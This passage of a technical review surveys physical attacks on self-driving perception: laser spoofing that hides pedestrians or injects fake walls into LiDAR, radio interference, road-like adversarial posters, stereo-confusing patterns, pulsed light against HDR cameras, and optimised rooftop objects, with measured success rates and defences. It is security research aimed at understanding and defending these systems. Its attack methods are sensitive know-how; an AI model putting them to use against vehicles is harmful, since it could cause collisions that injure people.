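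The table shows the results at 60 kilometres per hour and how often each detector found the pedestrian when there was no attack. All figures are percentages.

| Distance to the pedestrian (m) | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: found without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: found without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 100 |
| 50–60 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| 40–50 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 70 |
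| 30–40 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 53 |
| 20–30 | 96 | 100 | 50 | 49 |
| 10–20 | 85 | 100 | 72 | 50 |
| 0–10 | 85 | 50 | 27 | 32 |

On the Horizon, the attack kept the pedestrian concealed in at least 96 per cent of measurements until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 kilometres per hour, not counting reaction time. Speed made little difference. Between 20 and 30 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian when there was no attack, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time at 10 kilometres per hour and 96 per cent at 60.

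The AT128 results are weaker than the 100 per cent at long range suggests. Between 20 and 30 metres the attack succeeded half the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without it, so this figure is no evidence that the attack had an effect there. Within 10 metres the detector missed the pedestrian more often without the attack than with it, which suggests that these measurements vary a lot. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success at 20 metres mainly to scans in which their system did not detect the LiDAR's light and so did not start the attack. In stationary tests, where this happened less, the adaptive attack removed all the points in the targeted area on the AT128 and 96 per cent on the XT32. It also hid a parked car 12 metres from an XT32 in 98 per cent of scans over 15 seconds. These tests considerably weaken the nine-sensor study's conclusion that fingerprinting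 is the best protection against removal.

In a third test, the researchers injected a fake wall in front of a car carrying a VLP-32c at 60 kilometres per hour. The wall had an average of about 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres, but only 250 at 50 to 60 metres. Attackers cannot inject a freely chosen shape into a VLP-32c, but this probably mattered little here because neighbouring points on a wall are at almost the same distance. The researchers counted the points but did not report whether a detector identified them as an object.

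### When the software does the driving

The closed-loop test used a small electric vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, open-source driving software, with a VLP-32c on top. In the removal test, the vehicle approached an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV at up to 5 kilometres per hour, a low speed chosen to avoid damage. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short. Under high-frequency removal, it did not detect the mock car and drove into it. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at up to 15 kilometres per hour, the most the site allowed, when the attack injected a fake wall. The vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted.

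The five experiments with a moving vehicle differ in almost every respect.

| Test | Speed (km/h) | Driver | LiDAR | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal a pedestrian | up to 60 | Person | Livox Horizon | Livox neural network | At least 96% success beyond 20 m |
| Conceal a pedestrian | up to 60 | Person | Hesai AT128 | PointPillars | 100% success beyond 40 m at top speed |
| Inject a wall | 60 | Person | Velodyne VLP-32c | None reported | About 1,000 points at 20–30 m |
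| Conceal a mock car | up to 5 | Autoware | Velodyne VLP-32c | Clustering | Collision |
| Inject a wall | up to 15 | Autoware | Velodyne VLP-32c | Clustering | Vehicle stopped |

No experiment combined high speed with software that was driving the car. The software-driven car also had an older LiDAR without timing randomisation or fingerprinting, and its detector used clustering rather than a neural network. Clustering is a simple method that treats any group of neighbouring points as an object, so it will accept a wall of false points almost by definition. Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that the collisions and emergency stops would also occur at high speed, because the attacks worked at high speed in the sensor tests. That is reasonable for a car that relies on a single LiDAR of the same kind, but it is an inference from two separate sets of tests.

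*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software inside LiDARs, still describes laser spoofing as hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aiming, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. The 60-kilometre-per-hour tests show that sufficiently precise aiming is possible, at least on a straight, flat road with a LiDAR at a known height. Attackers need tight timing to create chosen shapes, but not for high-frequency removal. They still need to keep the laser on the sensor, because the real points return as soon as the false pulses stop.

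### Recovering the concealed points

After a high-frequency removal attack, the point cloud is almost all noise, so software that works only on the points can recover almost nothing. But for each measurement, the LiDAR first records a waveform, the strength of the incoming light over time, then picks out a peak and discards the rest. The real echo is often still in the waveform, hidden among stronger false pulses.

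In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) use the full waveform to recover the scene. Many LiDARs fire several lasers at once in slightly different directions. Real echoes arrive at different times because they come from different surfaces, while false pulses from a single outside source reach all the receivers in the same pattern. A neural network called PULSAR-Net learns to mark the false pulses, and the sensor then picks the strongest remaining peak. Subtracting the common pattern worked poorly because it left some false pulses and produced many false points.

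The researchers trained the network only on simulated waveforms and then tested it on a production-ready LiDAR. The network restored 92 per cent of the concealed vehicles in the stationary test and 73 per cent in the driving test. It can't be added to an ordinary LiDAR that outputs only finished points.

### ATLAS: nine detectors under a lasting attack

The sensor studies mostly used detectors from 2021 or earlier that process one scan at a time. Newer detectors combine several scans, which might help them detect when a car suddenly appears or vanishes. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 195 drives from the Waymo Open Dataset, each about 20 seconds long. Its benchmark alternates between 32 normal scans and 32 attacked ones, so each attack lasts about 3.2 seconds.

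All the attacks are simulated. For injection, the benchmark copies 100 to 1,000 LiDAR points of a real vehicle from another recording and places them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. It also deletes the real points that the fabricated vehicle would hide. The fabricated vehicle either keeps a constant distance from the car or stays still while the car approaches. For removal, the benchmark deletes points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a real vehicle, using the removal rates that the 2025 study measured for the AT128.

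An injection succeeds if a detected box matches the fabricated vehicle with an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no box matches the real vehicle at that threshold, so a detection in slightly the wrong place counts as a successful removal. The success rates exclude scans in which the simulated attack failed to start, so they measure the detector's resistance rather than the attacker's overall chance of success.

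The table shows five of the nine detectors. The injection column is for 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed place on the road, and all figures are percentages.

| Detector | mAP without attack | Injection success | Removal success, 20° sector | Removal success, 60° sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (one scan) | 65.7 | 32 | 100 | 77 |
| LoGoNet (one scan and cameras) | 68.6 | 37 | 100 | 68 |
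| DSVT (one scan) | 74.0 | 37 | 100 | 71 |
| MSF (eight scans) | 74.4 | 54 | 99 | 54 |
| PTT (history of 32 scans) | 74.9 | 50 | 99 | 50 |

Detectors with higher scores on normal data were generally better at finding a vehicle after a removal attack but accepted fabricated vehicles more often. The nine-sensor study had found a similar trade-off between versions of PointPillars trained on different data. In a 60-degree sector, the simulated removal attack leaves about 10 per cent of the points, which the better detectors can often use to find the vehicle. But in a 20-degree sector it leaves none, and the attack succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time against all nine detectors.

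A confidence cut-off would not reliably filter out the fabricated vehicles, because most detectors gave at least a fifth of them a confidence above 0.7. LoGoNet detected them about as often as the LiDAR-only detectors did, although its camera images showed no vehicle there.

ATLAS also measures how the success rate changes from scan to scan. In one removal test on a version of CenterPoint that combines four scans, the rate rose from zero to about 47 per cent after a single attacked scan, and to about 90 per cent once all four scans were affected. It fell to about 15 per cent with the first normal scan, even though the other three scans in memory were still damaged. For PTT, one normal scan cut the rate from about 85 to 10 per cent. These detectors give most weight to the latest scan, so they recover quickly once an attack ends, but earlier scans do little to protect them during it.

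Zhang and colleagues suspect that a common training method explains the weakness to injection. To give a detector more examples, engineers copy objects from one recording into another, and a copied object looks much like an injected vehicle. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by adding an early memory module to one of the detectors. Removal became slightly less successful, but injection succeeded about 3 percentage points more often, which fits the explanation. The evidence is indirect because the experiment left the copied objects in the training data unchanged.

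The injection results also assume that an attacker can place hundreds of points in the exact shape of a car, which the nine-sensor study found possible only on the VLP-16. Nobody has published such an attack on the Waymo sensor that recorded the data. The removal results are better supported because they use measured rates, but those rates come from a different LiDAR, and the benchmark has not been checked against a physical attack.

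### Electromagnetic interference

Strong radio signals, like lasers, can change a LiDAR's output, because the wires and circuits inside the sensor can act as unintended antennas. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on five commercial LiDARs in *PhantomLiDAR*, presented in 2025, and produced small distance errors, missing points, false points and a complete shutdown.

Some of these effects come from the sensor's own safety functions. LiDARs monitor their temperature and the movement of their scanning parts. If interference falsifies those readings, the sensor may discard its points or switch itself off as if it had a real fault. After a shutdown, someone has to restart it by hand.

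Jin and colleagues injected more than 16,000 false points on the VLP-16. The interference affects almost the full circle around the sensor, while a laser reaches only part of it, and the interference needs much less precise aiming. Its main weakness is range. It concealed a car at distances of up to 5.5 metres, and the attacker had to be within half a metre to shut the sensor down.

They also tested removal against a VLP-16 on a car moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour. The detector missed the attacker's car in 87.2 per cent of 500 frames when the attacker drove close to the target car, and in 83.5 per cent of 200 frames when the target car turned past a stationary attacker within 4 metres. The distance errors mattered far less. With random errors of up to 10 centimetres, all five tested detectors kept more than 92 per cent of their normal AP.

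### Spoofing in the rain

Rain weakens a LiDAR's echoes, so real objects return fewer points. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues argue in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that this helps attackers, because a small group of false points stands out less in a sparse scene. Wet roads also reflect light away from the sensor. The resulting gap in the ground points looks like the shadow behind a solid object, which can mislead software that checks detected objects for a plausible shadow.

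Their simulations only partly support the first argument. A search program looked for the smallest set of false points that made PointPillars report a car, counting even low-confidence boxes that overlapped it by little more than 10 per cent. Between 10 and 20 metres, the attack needed 20 points in every kind of weather. Rain reduced the number only between 20 and 24 metres, in some cases to two. At that distance, with a simulated VLP-16 in heavy rain, the attack succeeded in only 20 per cent of cases, and the detector found real cars no more often than that.

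Rain also shortens the distance from which an attacker can pick up the LiDAR's signal, but Capraru and colleagues calculate that this distance is still at least 6 metres. They simulated the false points, so they did not test whether an attacker could place 20 of them accurately in real rain.

### Production robotaxis

None of these studies tested an attack on a production robotaxi. Sato and colleagues could not buy the LiDARs that Waymo makes for its own cars, and their nine-sensor study also leaves out longer-wavelength LiDARs. Before publishing the road tests, they warned companies that make highly automated cars with LiDAR, and acknowledge that those companies may have their own countermeasures.

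Having several LiDARs would make a robotaxi harder to attack if their views overlapped. Sato and colleagues argue that the views probably don't overlap, because LiDARs scanning the same area interfere with each other, and that an attacker could also use several devices. They tested neither claim on a car with more than one LiDAR.

The more important difference is that self-driving vehicles can also detect objects with cameras and radar. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, concludes that removing an object from the LiDAR data leads to a collision only if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion. BEVFusion's performance collapses without LiDAR, which suggests that some research detectors meet this condition, but it isn't known how strongly production systems depend on LiDAR. Sato and colleagues cite their Autoware test when they call sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence,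 but the vehicle in that test detected objects from LiDAR points alone, so the test doesn't show whether fusion is sufficient.

High-frequency removal is also conspicuous because it fills part of the point cloud with random noise that rarely occurs in normal driving. A car could recognise from this noise that its sensor is unreliable and slow down, but neither closed-loop test included such a check. The same research group's newest spoofing paper, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), concerns different software, which uses LiDAR to work out the vehicle's own position.

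## Camera-based 3D detection misled by printed patterns and light

Laser spoofing falsifies a distance that a LiDAR has measured, but camera-based software infers distance, either from visual cues that a network learned in training or by comparing the views of two cameras. An attacker can disturb both kinds of inference by changing how the scene looks, without touching the car.

### Why images leave distance uncertain

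In a single image, one cue to distance is apparent size. An object of real height H at distance Z appears

h = fH/Z

pixels tall, where f is again the focal length in pixels. Suppose f = 1000 and a vehicle fills 100 pixels. If it is a car 1.5 metres tall, it is 15 metres away, but if it is a van 2 metres tall, it is 20 metres away. A mistake about what the object is therefore becomes a mistake about where it is. Another cue is the place where the object meets the road. On a flat road, each row of pixels below the horizon corresponds to one distance, but only if the object really stands there and isn't just a picture on the surface.

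A detector learns such cues from its training images, and a flat picture can reproduce many of them. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 200,000 images of nearly 3,000 scenes with flat artworks and objects that look three-dimensional to people. The illusions also fooled leading methods for estimating depth, including those that compare two or more views.

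### Road-like posters that create fabricated vehicles

A poster lying on the road can make a camera-based detector report a vehicle where there is none. The first posters of this kind, called AdvPoster, had vivid abstract patterns that a driver would easily notice. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) present AdvRoad, a method for making posters that look like ordinary road surface.

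AdvRoad trains a network to generate posters that look like road but make the target detector report a vehicle where they are placed. A second network, trained on photographs of real roads, scores how closely each poster resembles road, and the detector's output shows how close it is to reporting a vehicle. AdvRoad then adjusts the poster to the particular scene. Both stages use the detector's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

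The researchers tested AdvRoad on BEVFormer, BEVDet and BEVDet4D, each with two image encoders. BEVDet estimates a depth for each part of the image before moving its features to the ground grid, much like the camera branch of BEVFusion. BEVDet4D also uses earlier frames. The researchers digitally inserted car-sized posters into nuScenes images, within 10 metres of the car, and made 2,000 attempts per detector. An attempt succeeded if the detector placed an object's centre within a set distance of the poster's centre, regardless of the reported box's size and heading.

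The table gives the success rates in per cent. "Car picture" means a photograph of a real vehicle used as the poster.

| Detector (image encoder) | Car picture, within 2 m | AdvRoad, within 2 m | AdvRoad, within 0.5 m | AdvPoster, within 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (ResNet50) | 30.4 | 62.6 | 23.3 | 91.0 |
| BEVDet (Swin-T) | 25.7 | 60.2 | 28.8 | 91.8 |
| BEVDet4D (ResNet50) | 45.1 | 49.1 | 17.7 | 86.9 |
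| BEVDet4D (Swin-T) | 23.4 | 39.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| BEVFormer (ResNet50) | 6.3 | 44.5 | 8.2 | 82.6 |
| BEVFormer (Swin-T) | 20.9 | 37.3 | 8.9 | 83.9 |

Without a poster, a detection fell within 2 metres of the chosen spot in at most 1.5 per cent of cases. The car picture was a flat photograph that nobody had optimised to fool a detector, yet it made one version of BEVDet4D report a vehicle in almost half of the attempts. This suggests that these detectors rely heavily on what a vehicle looks like and check only weakly whether the object rises above the road.

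Several features of the test favour the attacker. The detectors kept every box with a confidence above 0.1, well below the 0.3 cut-off that Schreier and colleagues used in their driving system. The BEVFormer models were small versions, with an mAP of about 27 per cent on nuScenes. The highest success rates also depend on fitting the poster to the scene. For BEVDet with the ResNet50 encoder, success fell from 62.6 to 23.4 per cent when the posters came straight from the generator.

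Looking like road also makes AdvRoad less effective, since AdvPoster succeeded far more often on every detector. AdvPoster's weakness is that it consists of a single recognisable pattern. Against detectors retrained on examples of the posters, it succeeded in less than 2 per cent of attempts, while AdvRoad still succeeded in about 20 per cent. The evidence that people would overlook an AdvRoad poster is weaker, because it comes from example images and a neural-network score comparing pictures with and without the poster, not from tests with drivers.

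### Other detectors and printed posters

Wang and colleagues also tested AdvRoad as a black-box attack. They took the ten posters that worked best on one detector and tried them on the others. The posters transferred better between detectors with the same image encoder. Those made for the Swin-T version of BEVDet succeeded in 25.5 per cent of attempts against BEVDet4D with Swin-T, but in only 10.5 per cent against BEVDet4D with ResNet50. Posters made for BEVFormer succeeded in as few as 2.4 per cent of attempts against the BEVDet family, barely more than with no poster. The two families move image features to the ground grid in different ways, so the researchers suspect that the posters exploit different features.

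For the physical test, the team built a platform with a forward-facing camera and trained a detector for that camera. The team used a LiDAR on the platform only to label the training data. They then made a poster for this detector and printed it on cheap banner fabric.

| Condition | Successful attempts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 170 of 344 | 49.4 |
| Shade | 78 of 276 | 28.3 |
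| Wrinkled poster | 103 of 256 | 40.2 |
| Partly covered poster | 92 of 210 | 43.8 |
| Indoors | 57 of 292 | 19.5 |

Wrinkling or partly covering the posters mostly shifted the reported vehicle's position slightly. Lighting had a larger effect, because the pattern differs only slightly from real road and a change in colour can hide the difference. The researchers did not test the posters in rain or darkness, but expect them to work poorly in both.

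These rates count separate attempts, while a planner usually reacts to an object that persists. The tracker used by Schreier and colleagues needs four consecutive frames. If each frame were an independent trial with a success rate of 49.4 per cent, the attack would succeed in four given consecutive frames only about 6 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real runs of false detections are probably longer than this calculation implies, but the experiment did not measure them. It also did not connect the detector to driving software, so the paper's warning about emergency braking is a prediction.

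### How two cameras measure distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. The distance is

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and d is the disparity, the number of pixels by which the object shifts from one image to the other. With f = 1000 and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a disparity of 8 pixels gives 1000 × 0.12/8 = 15 metres. An error of one pixel, from 8 to 7, changes this to about 17 metres. At 30 metres, where the disparity is 4, the same one-pixel error gives 40 metres.

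To calculate distance, the software must first find the same point in both images. Once calibration has aligned the images, the software only has to search along one row. For a small patch in the left image, a basic algorithm tries each possible disparity in the right image, scores how similar the two patches are and keeps the best match. More advanced algorithms also penalise sudden jumps in distance between neighbouring pixels, and neural networks learn how to compare patches.

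A repeating pattern makes this search ambiguous. Suppose the object 15 metres away has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels in the image. The stripes line up at the correct disparity of 8 pixels, but also at 4 and 12, which correspond to 30 and 10 metres. All three matches look almost equally good, so small differences determine which one the search selects. An error of one stripe can make the object appear 15 metres too far away or 5 metres too close.

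Earlier attacks also exploited false matches. *DoubleStar* (2021) showed that stereo software could match two separate bright spots as one object and so report a nearby obstacle. Researchers had also misled stereo networks with repeated textures in digital images, but Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* (2025) that simple repetition worked poorly in physical patches.

### Illusion of Depth

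*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple patterns can mislead a stereo camera's depth estimates in the physical world. It traces the weakness to the camera's pixel sampling and calibration. Both can presumably make a regular pattern look slightly different in the left and right images, enough for a wrong match to score better than the right one. By changing the pattern, an attacker can control the estimated distance of a real obstacle without optimising anything against a neural network.

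The tests covered two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that fuses stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of these cameras, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. The error is larger in the "farther" direction, as expected from the formula.

The team also tested the attack with a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled site. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the researchers projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle, causing the following vehicle's software to underestimate the distance to part of it. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The researchers showed that the attack could work at up to 40 kilometres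 per hour, but only in the CARLA simulator.

An error of this size could plausibly trigger emergency braking. At 40 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop. If a vehicle 20 metres ahead suddenly appears to be 8 metres away, that distance calls for braking as hard as possible, which the driver behind may not expect. An obstacle that appears too far away could be more dangerous, because the car would start braking late. The braking test demonstrates only errors that make an obstacle appear too close.

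Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that regular structures such as the bars of a fence can cause some of these errors without an attacker, which makes this a safety problem as well as a security problem.

Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose one based on the similarity scores that stereo matching already calculates. Several nearly equal scores indicate a repeating pattern, so the software can detect and suppress the false distance. For neural networks, the team addressed the cause by changing the models themselves to respond differently to such patterns, instead of adding more training examples. But even when the software detects an ambiguous match, it cannot always determine which match is correct, so the car may still need another source for the distance.

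Stereo attacks don't apply directly to every camera-based detector. BEVDet and BEVFormer use six cameras that mostly point in different directions, so they rely much more on learned cues than on matching two views.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

A third kind of attack damages the image before any software estimates depth. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to show detail in both bright and dark areas. One common method takes several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for shadows, and merges them. This works only if the light stays about the same throughout.

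In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) break this assumption with FLASH, an attack that uses pulsed light. The pulses add more light to some exposures than to others, so the camera merges inconsistent images. Depending on the camera, the result can be too dark, too bright or low in contrast. Flickering LED lamps already cause milder versions of this problem. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera but does not need access to it, knowledge of how it merges exposures or exact synchronisation with it.

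The researchers compared FLASH with steady light of the same measured brightness and with light flashing at random frequencies, which helps separate the effect of the timing from ordinary glare. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light, and about a quarter were that much darker than under random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, the share was about a third in both comparisons. The Wyze camera also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the 20 control trials. Several other cameras mainly produced brighter images.

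The percentages need careful interpretation because the Wyze test took place in near darkness and the controls lit up the scene. Median brightness on the video's scale was 68.2 under steady light, but only 11.2 with no added light and 9.0 under FLASH. A camera operating without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30 per cent of frames, depending on the control. Extreme darkening was much rarer on that camera, so the fault in merging exposures seems real, but it doesn't explain every effect of the light.

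The driving-related test used a comma 3X, a camera device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car. The screen showed a green path when the road was clear, a red blocked path when an object was in front of the car, and neither under FLASH. In the part of the image containing a traffic cone, brightness fell by at least half in 23 per cent of frames, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8 per cent. Brightness and contrast rose in the area around a pedestrian, although glare and a dark band covered part of the road. The researchers did not observe OpenPilot's internal detections, so a missing path on the screen does not show that the software missed the object or that a moving car would have hit it.

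Daylight and distance limit the attack. In simulation, the attack changed the image by less than about 8 per cent in daylight, and its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. Cameras that record all their exposures at the same moment should be much less vulnerable.

Domeke and colleagues also tested a defence that compares each exposure's brightness with the expected value and leaves out any abnormal exposure before merging. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median brightness error fell from 60.5 to 12.6 per cent. However, the test corrupted only the longest exposure, and real traffic contains headlights, indicators and other sudden changes that might cause false rejections.

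### What the attacker must know, and what another sensor would show

The three attacks differ in how much knowledge they require and in how clearly another sensor would contradict the error.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | LiDAR reading | Radar reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRoad | The detector's structure and weights; unknown detectors are much harder to fool | Flat road where the camera reports a vehicle | No vehicle, but a missing return is weaker evidence |
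| Illusion of Depth | Nothing about a network's weights; a chosen false distance probably requires some knowledge of the camera | The true distance | The true distance, if radar detects the obstacle |
| FLASH | That the camera merges successive exposures | Solid objects still visible, but not the content of signs or the colour of traffic lights | As for LiDAR, with less detail |

LiDAR measurements would therefore conflict with the camera's output in all three cases, at least where the error concerns a solid object or its distance. A flat poster has no height for a laser to measure, unlike the specially shaped objects that can fool a LiDAR detector. Radar helps most when a real obstacle appears at the wrong distance. It helps less against a poster, because real objects sometimes reflect little radar too.

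The evidence helps only if the software uses it. In the ATLAS tests, LoGoNet often accepted a fabricated vehicle even when the sensors contradicted each other. Other researchers have misled fused detectors using camera patterns alone. Bhupathiraju and colleagues included a model with LiDAR input among their targets, and the University of Florida reports that they found the same basic weakness across the systems they tested. A damaged image can also remain a valid video frame, so a fused detector may keep giving it full weight.

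A car with only cameras has to find signs of a fake in the images themselves. It could compare frames over time, since a real vehicle hides more and more of the road behind it as the car approaches, while a poster stays flat. AdvRoad posters fooled BEVDet4D, which uses earlier frames, less often than they fooled BEVDet, but the more conspicuous AdvPoster still fooled both in about nine out of ten attempts.

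## Physical objects that detectors miss

A poster lying on the road can fool a camera, but LiDAR measurements show that it is flat. A solid adversarial object can fool a LiDAR-based detector through its shape. The object reflects laser pulses normally, so every point in the cloud is a correct measurement, but the neural network misinterprets the points. The object needs no power supply, aiming or timing. Researchers use computer search to find shapes that the detector handles badly.

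### Searching for a shape

The search usually starts from an ordinary shape, such as a sphere or a chair, in the form of a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. A program then repeats four steps:

1. It places the mesh in a recorded road scene, calculates where each laser beam would hit it and adds the resulting points to the scan.
2. It runs the detector and reads the confidence of every box that overlaps the target.
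3. It moves the corners of the triangles slightly, in a direction that lowers those confidences.
4. It keeps the shape within limits on size and smoothness.

A shape developed on a single scene may work only from one distance and angle. The program therefore cycles through thousands of scenes and looks for the shape M that minimises

average over scenes of D(M) + λR(M)

where D measures how strongly the detector still reports the target, R measures the roughness of the surface, and λ sets the balance between them. Without R, the search could produce spikes that nobody could manufacture.

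The best-known version comes from Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*. They worked at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which had run the test car in Tempe. In their version, each box that overlaps the target adds

−IoU × ln(1 − s)

to D, where s is the confidence of the box and IoU its overlap with the real object. A box with an overlap of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 1.84, while the same box with a confidence of 0.1 adds only 0.08. The search therefore works hardest on confident, well-placed boxes. It has to suppress all of them, because a single remaining box is enough to report the car.

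With white-box access to the detector, the program can use gradients to calculate how moving each corner of the mesh would change the detector's confidence. This doesn't work well on some detectors, such as those that record only whether a block of space contains any points, because moving the surface slightly usually doesn't change what they record. A black-box search instead keeps a group of candidate shapes, combines the best ones, adds random changes and tests the results. Tu and colleagues found that the black-box search worked about as well as the white-box one on one detector.

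### A rooftop object that hides the car beneath it

Tu and colleagues put their object on the roof of a car and tried to hide the whole car. They simulated this on 6,544 KITTI cars that had not been part of the search. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector found the car without the object but reported no box with an IoU above 0.7 when the object was added.

The success rate reached 80.9 per cent on one version of PIXOR, a LiDAR detector that uses a bird's-eye view. A sphere of the same size had little effect. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of objects developed on one detector and tested on others.

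| Object developed on | Tested on PIXOR | Tested on PointRCNN | Tested on PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3 | 20.1 | 8.2 |
| PointRCNN | 33.3 | 32.3 | 20.5 |
| PointPillars | 54.9 | 28.4 | 57.5 |

PointRCNN resisted the attack best. It can start a box from any point, and a nearby car returns so many points that the search could not suppress all the boxes. The attack on PointRCNN almost always failed close to the sensor and worked better at a distance. On the version of PIXOR with the 80.9 per cent success rate, nearby cars were the easiest to hide, which is more dangerous because the self-driving vehicle has less time to brake.

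The success rates include some cars that the detector still reported, but in slightly the wrong place. These detections fail the 0.7 limit, as in the earlier example of a box 1 metre too far forward, although a planner would still brake for the car.

Even an unmodified couch on the roof made the detector miss the car in 23.3 per cent of cases, and an unmodified canoe did so in 26.9 per cent. Small changes to the objects' surfaces raised these rates to 68.6 and 59.5 per cent, although people could still easily recognise the objects. Cars carrying furniture are rare in the training data, so this is a safety problem even without an attacker.

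This vulnerability is also fairly easy to reduce. Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on the roofs of some cars, then repeated the search against the retrained detector. The attack's success rate fell from 77.3 to 14.4 per cent, while AP on normal data stayed about the same.

This study included no physical trial, but an earlier one, *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), did. It tested a printed object designed to go undetected itself, rather than to hide a car. As a car with a LiDAR drove past, Baidu's Apollo software missed the object in all 36 frames. The software also missed a plain box in 6 of 18 frames. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so 36 misses are weaker evidence than 36 misses in separate trials would be.

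### One object for both camera and LiDAR

Sensor fusion should help against such objects as long as one sensor still provides correct evidence. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to remove that protection by changing an object's shape. A sticker changes the camera image but barely affects the point cloud, whereas a dent moves the LiDAR points and also alters the outline and shading that the camera records.

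Their program calculates the image and the point cloud from the same mesh, using each sensor's position on the car. Some detectors count the points in each cell of a grid. The count stays the same until a point crosses a cell border and then jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. The researchers therefore replaced the sharp border with a gradual one during the search. The attack is white-box and targets the fusion methods in two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware.

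| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object, 100 KITTI scenes each, simulated | Success rate above 91% |
| Object tested on a different fusion method, simulated | About 75% success |
| Printed object, LiDAR on a real vehicle | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed object in a miniature scene, camera and LiDAR | Missed by both at 85–90% of 20 positions |
| Apollo car in a driving simulator, 100 runs | Collision in every run |
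| The same simulation with a normal traffic cone | No collisions |

Success here means the driving system failed to detect the object. The success rate averaged above 95 per cent across varied car positions and angles of approach. A user study also found the object inconspicuous from a driver's viewpoint.

The simulated collisions are the strongest result, because a complete driving system acted on the missed detection and the normal cone provides a clear comparison. The physical evidence is more limited because the test with a real vehicle used only the LiDAR, the test with both sensors was done in miniature, and no self-driving car approached the printed object on a road.

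### The attacks under one protocol

Studies of adversarial objects use different detectors, objects and definitions of success, and few have released their code. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, tested rooftop objects on five LiDAR detectors under the same conditions. They define the success rate as the share of its normal mAP that a detector loses:

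success rate = (normal mAP − mAP with the object) / normal mAP

A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would therefore count as 25 per cent success. Tu and colleagues counted individual cars, so their figures are not comparable with these. The table gives the white-box results on KITTI for full 3D boxes, in per cent.

| Detector | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
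| PointPillars | 26.3 | 36.3 | 44.0 |
| PointRCNN | 15.3 | 22.4 | 35.2 |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5 | 7.0 | 32.0 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2 | 21.5 | 29.8 |
| SECOND | 9.6 | 12.7 | 17.5 |

The new method, which uses a different measure of the detector's confidence, worked best in every test. But even the plain sphere had a considerable effect, and on PV-RCNN it worked better than the older method's optimised shape.

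When Cheng and colleagues compared only the boxes' outlines on the ground, the losses were much smaller. The new method's success ranged from 7.8 to 23.9 per cent, and the sphere's effect on Voxel R-CNN fell from 11.2 to 1.2 per cent. This is probably because an object on the roof makes the detector misestimate the car's height. That error lowers the 3D score but matters little for planning, which mainly depends on the car's position on the road.

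Optimisation often achieved little without white-box access. Objects optimised on PointPillars lowered Voxel R-CNN's 3D score by 11.1 per cent, almost exactly as much as the sphere did. There were exceptions, such as an object optimised on PointRCNN that lowered PointPillars' score by 47.4 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the sphere.

The team also transferred the objects from KITTI to data from the CARLA simulator. The sphere did at least as well as the optimised shapes on PV-RCNN and SECOND, and equally well on Voxel R-CNN, but optimisation made a clear difference against PointPillars. In a scene where a car cut into the lane, PointPillars' mAP was 0.61 with nothing on the car's roof, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 with an optimised object.

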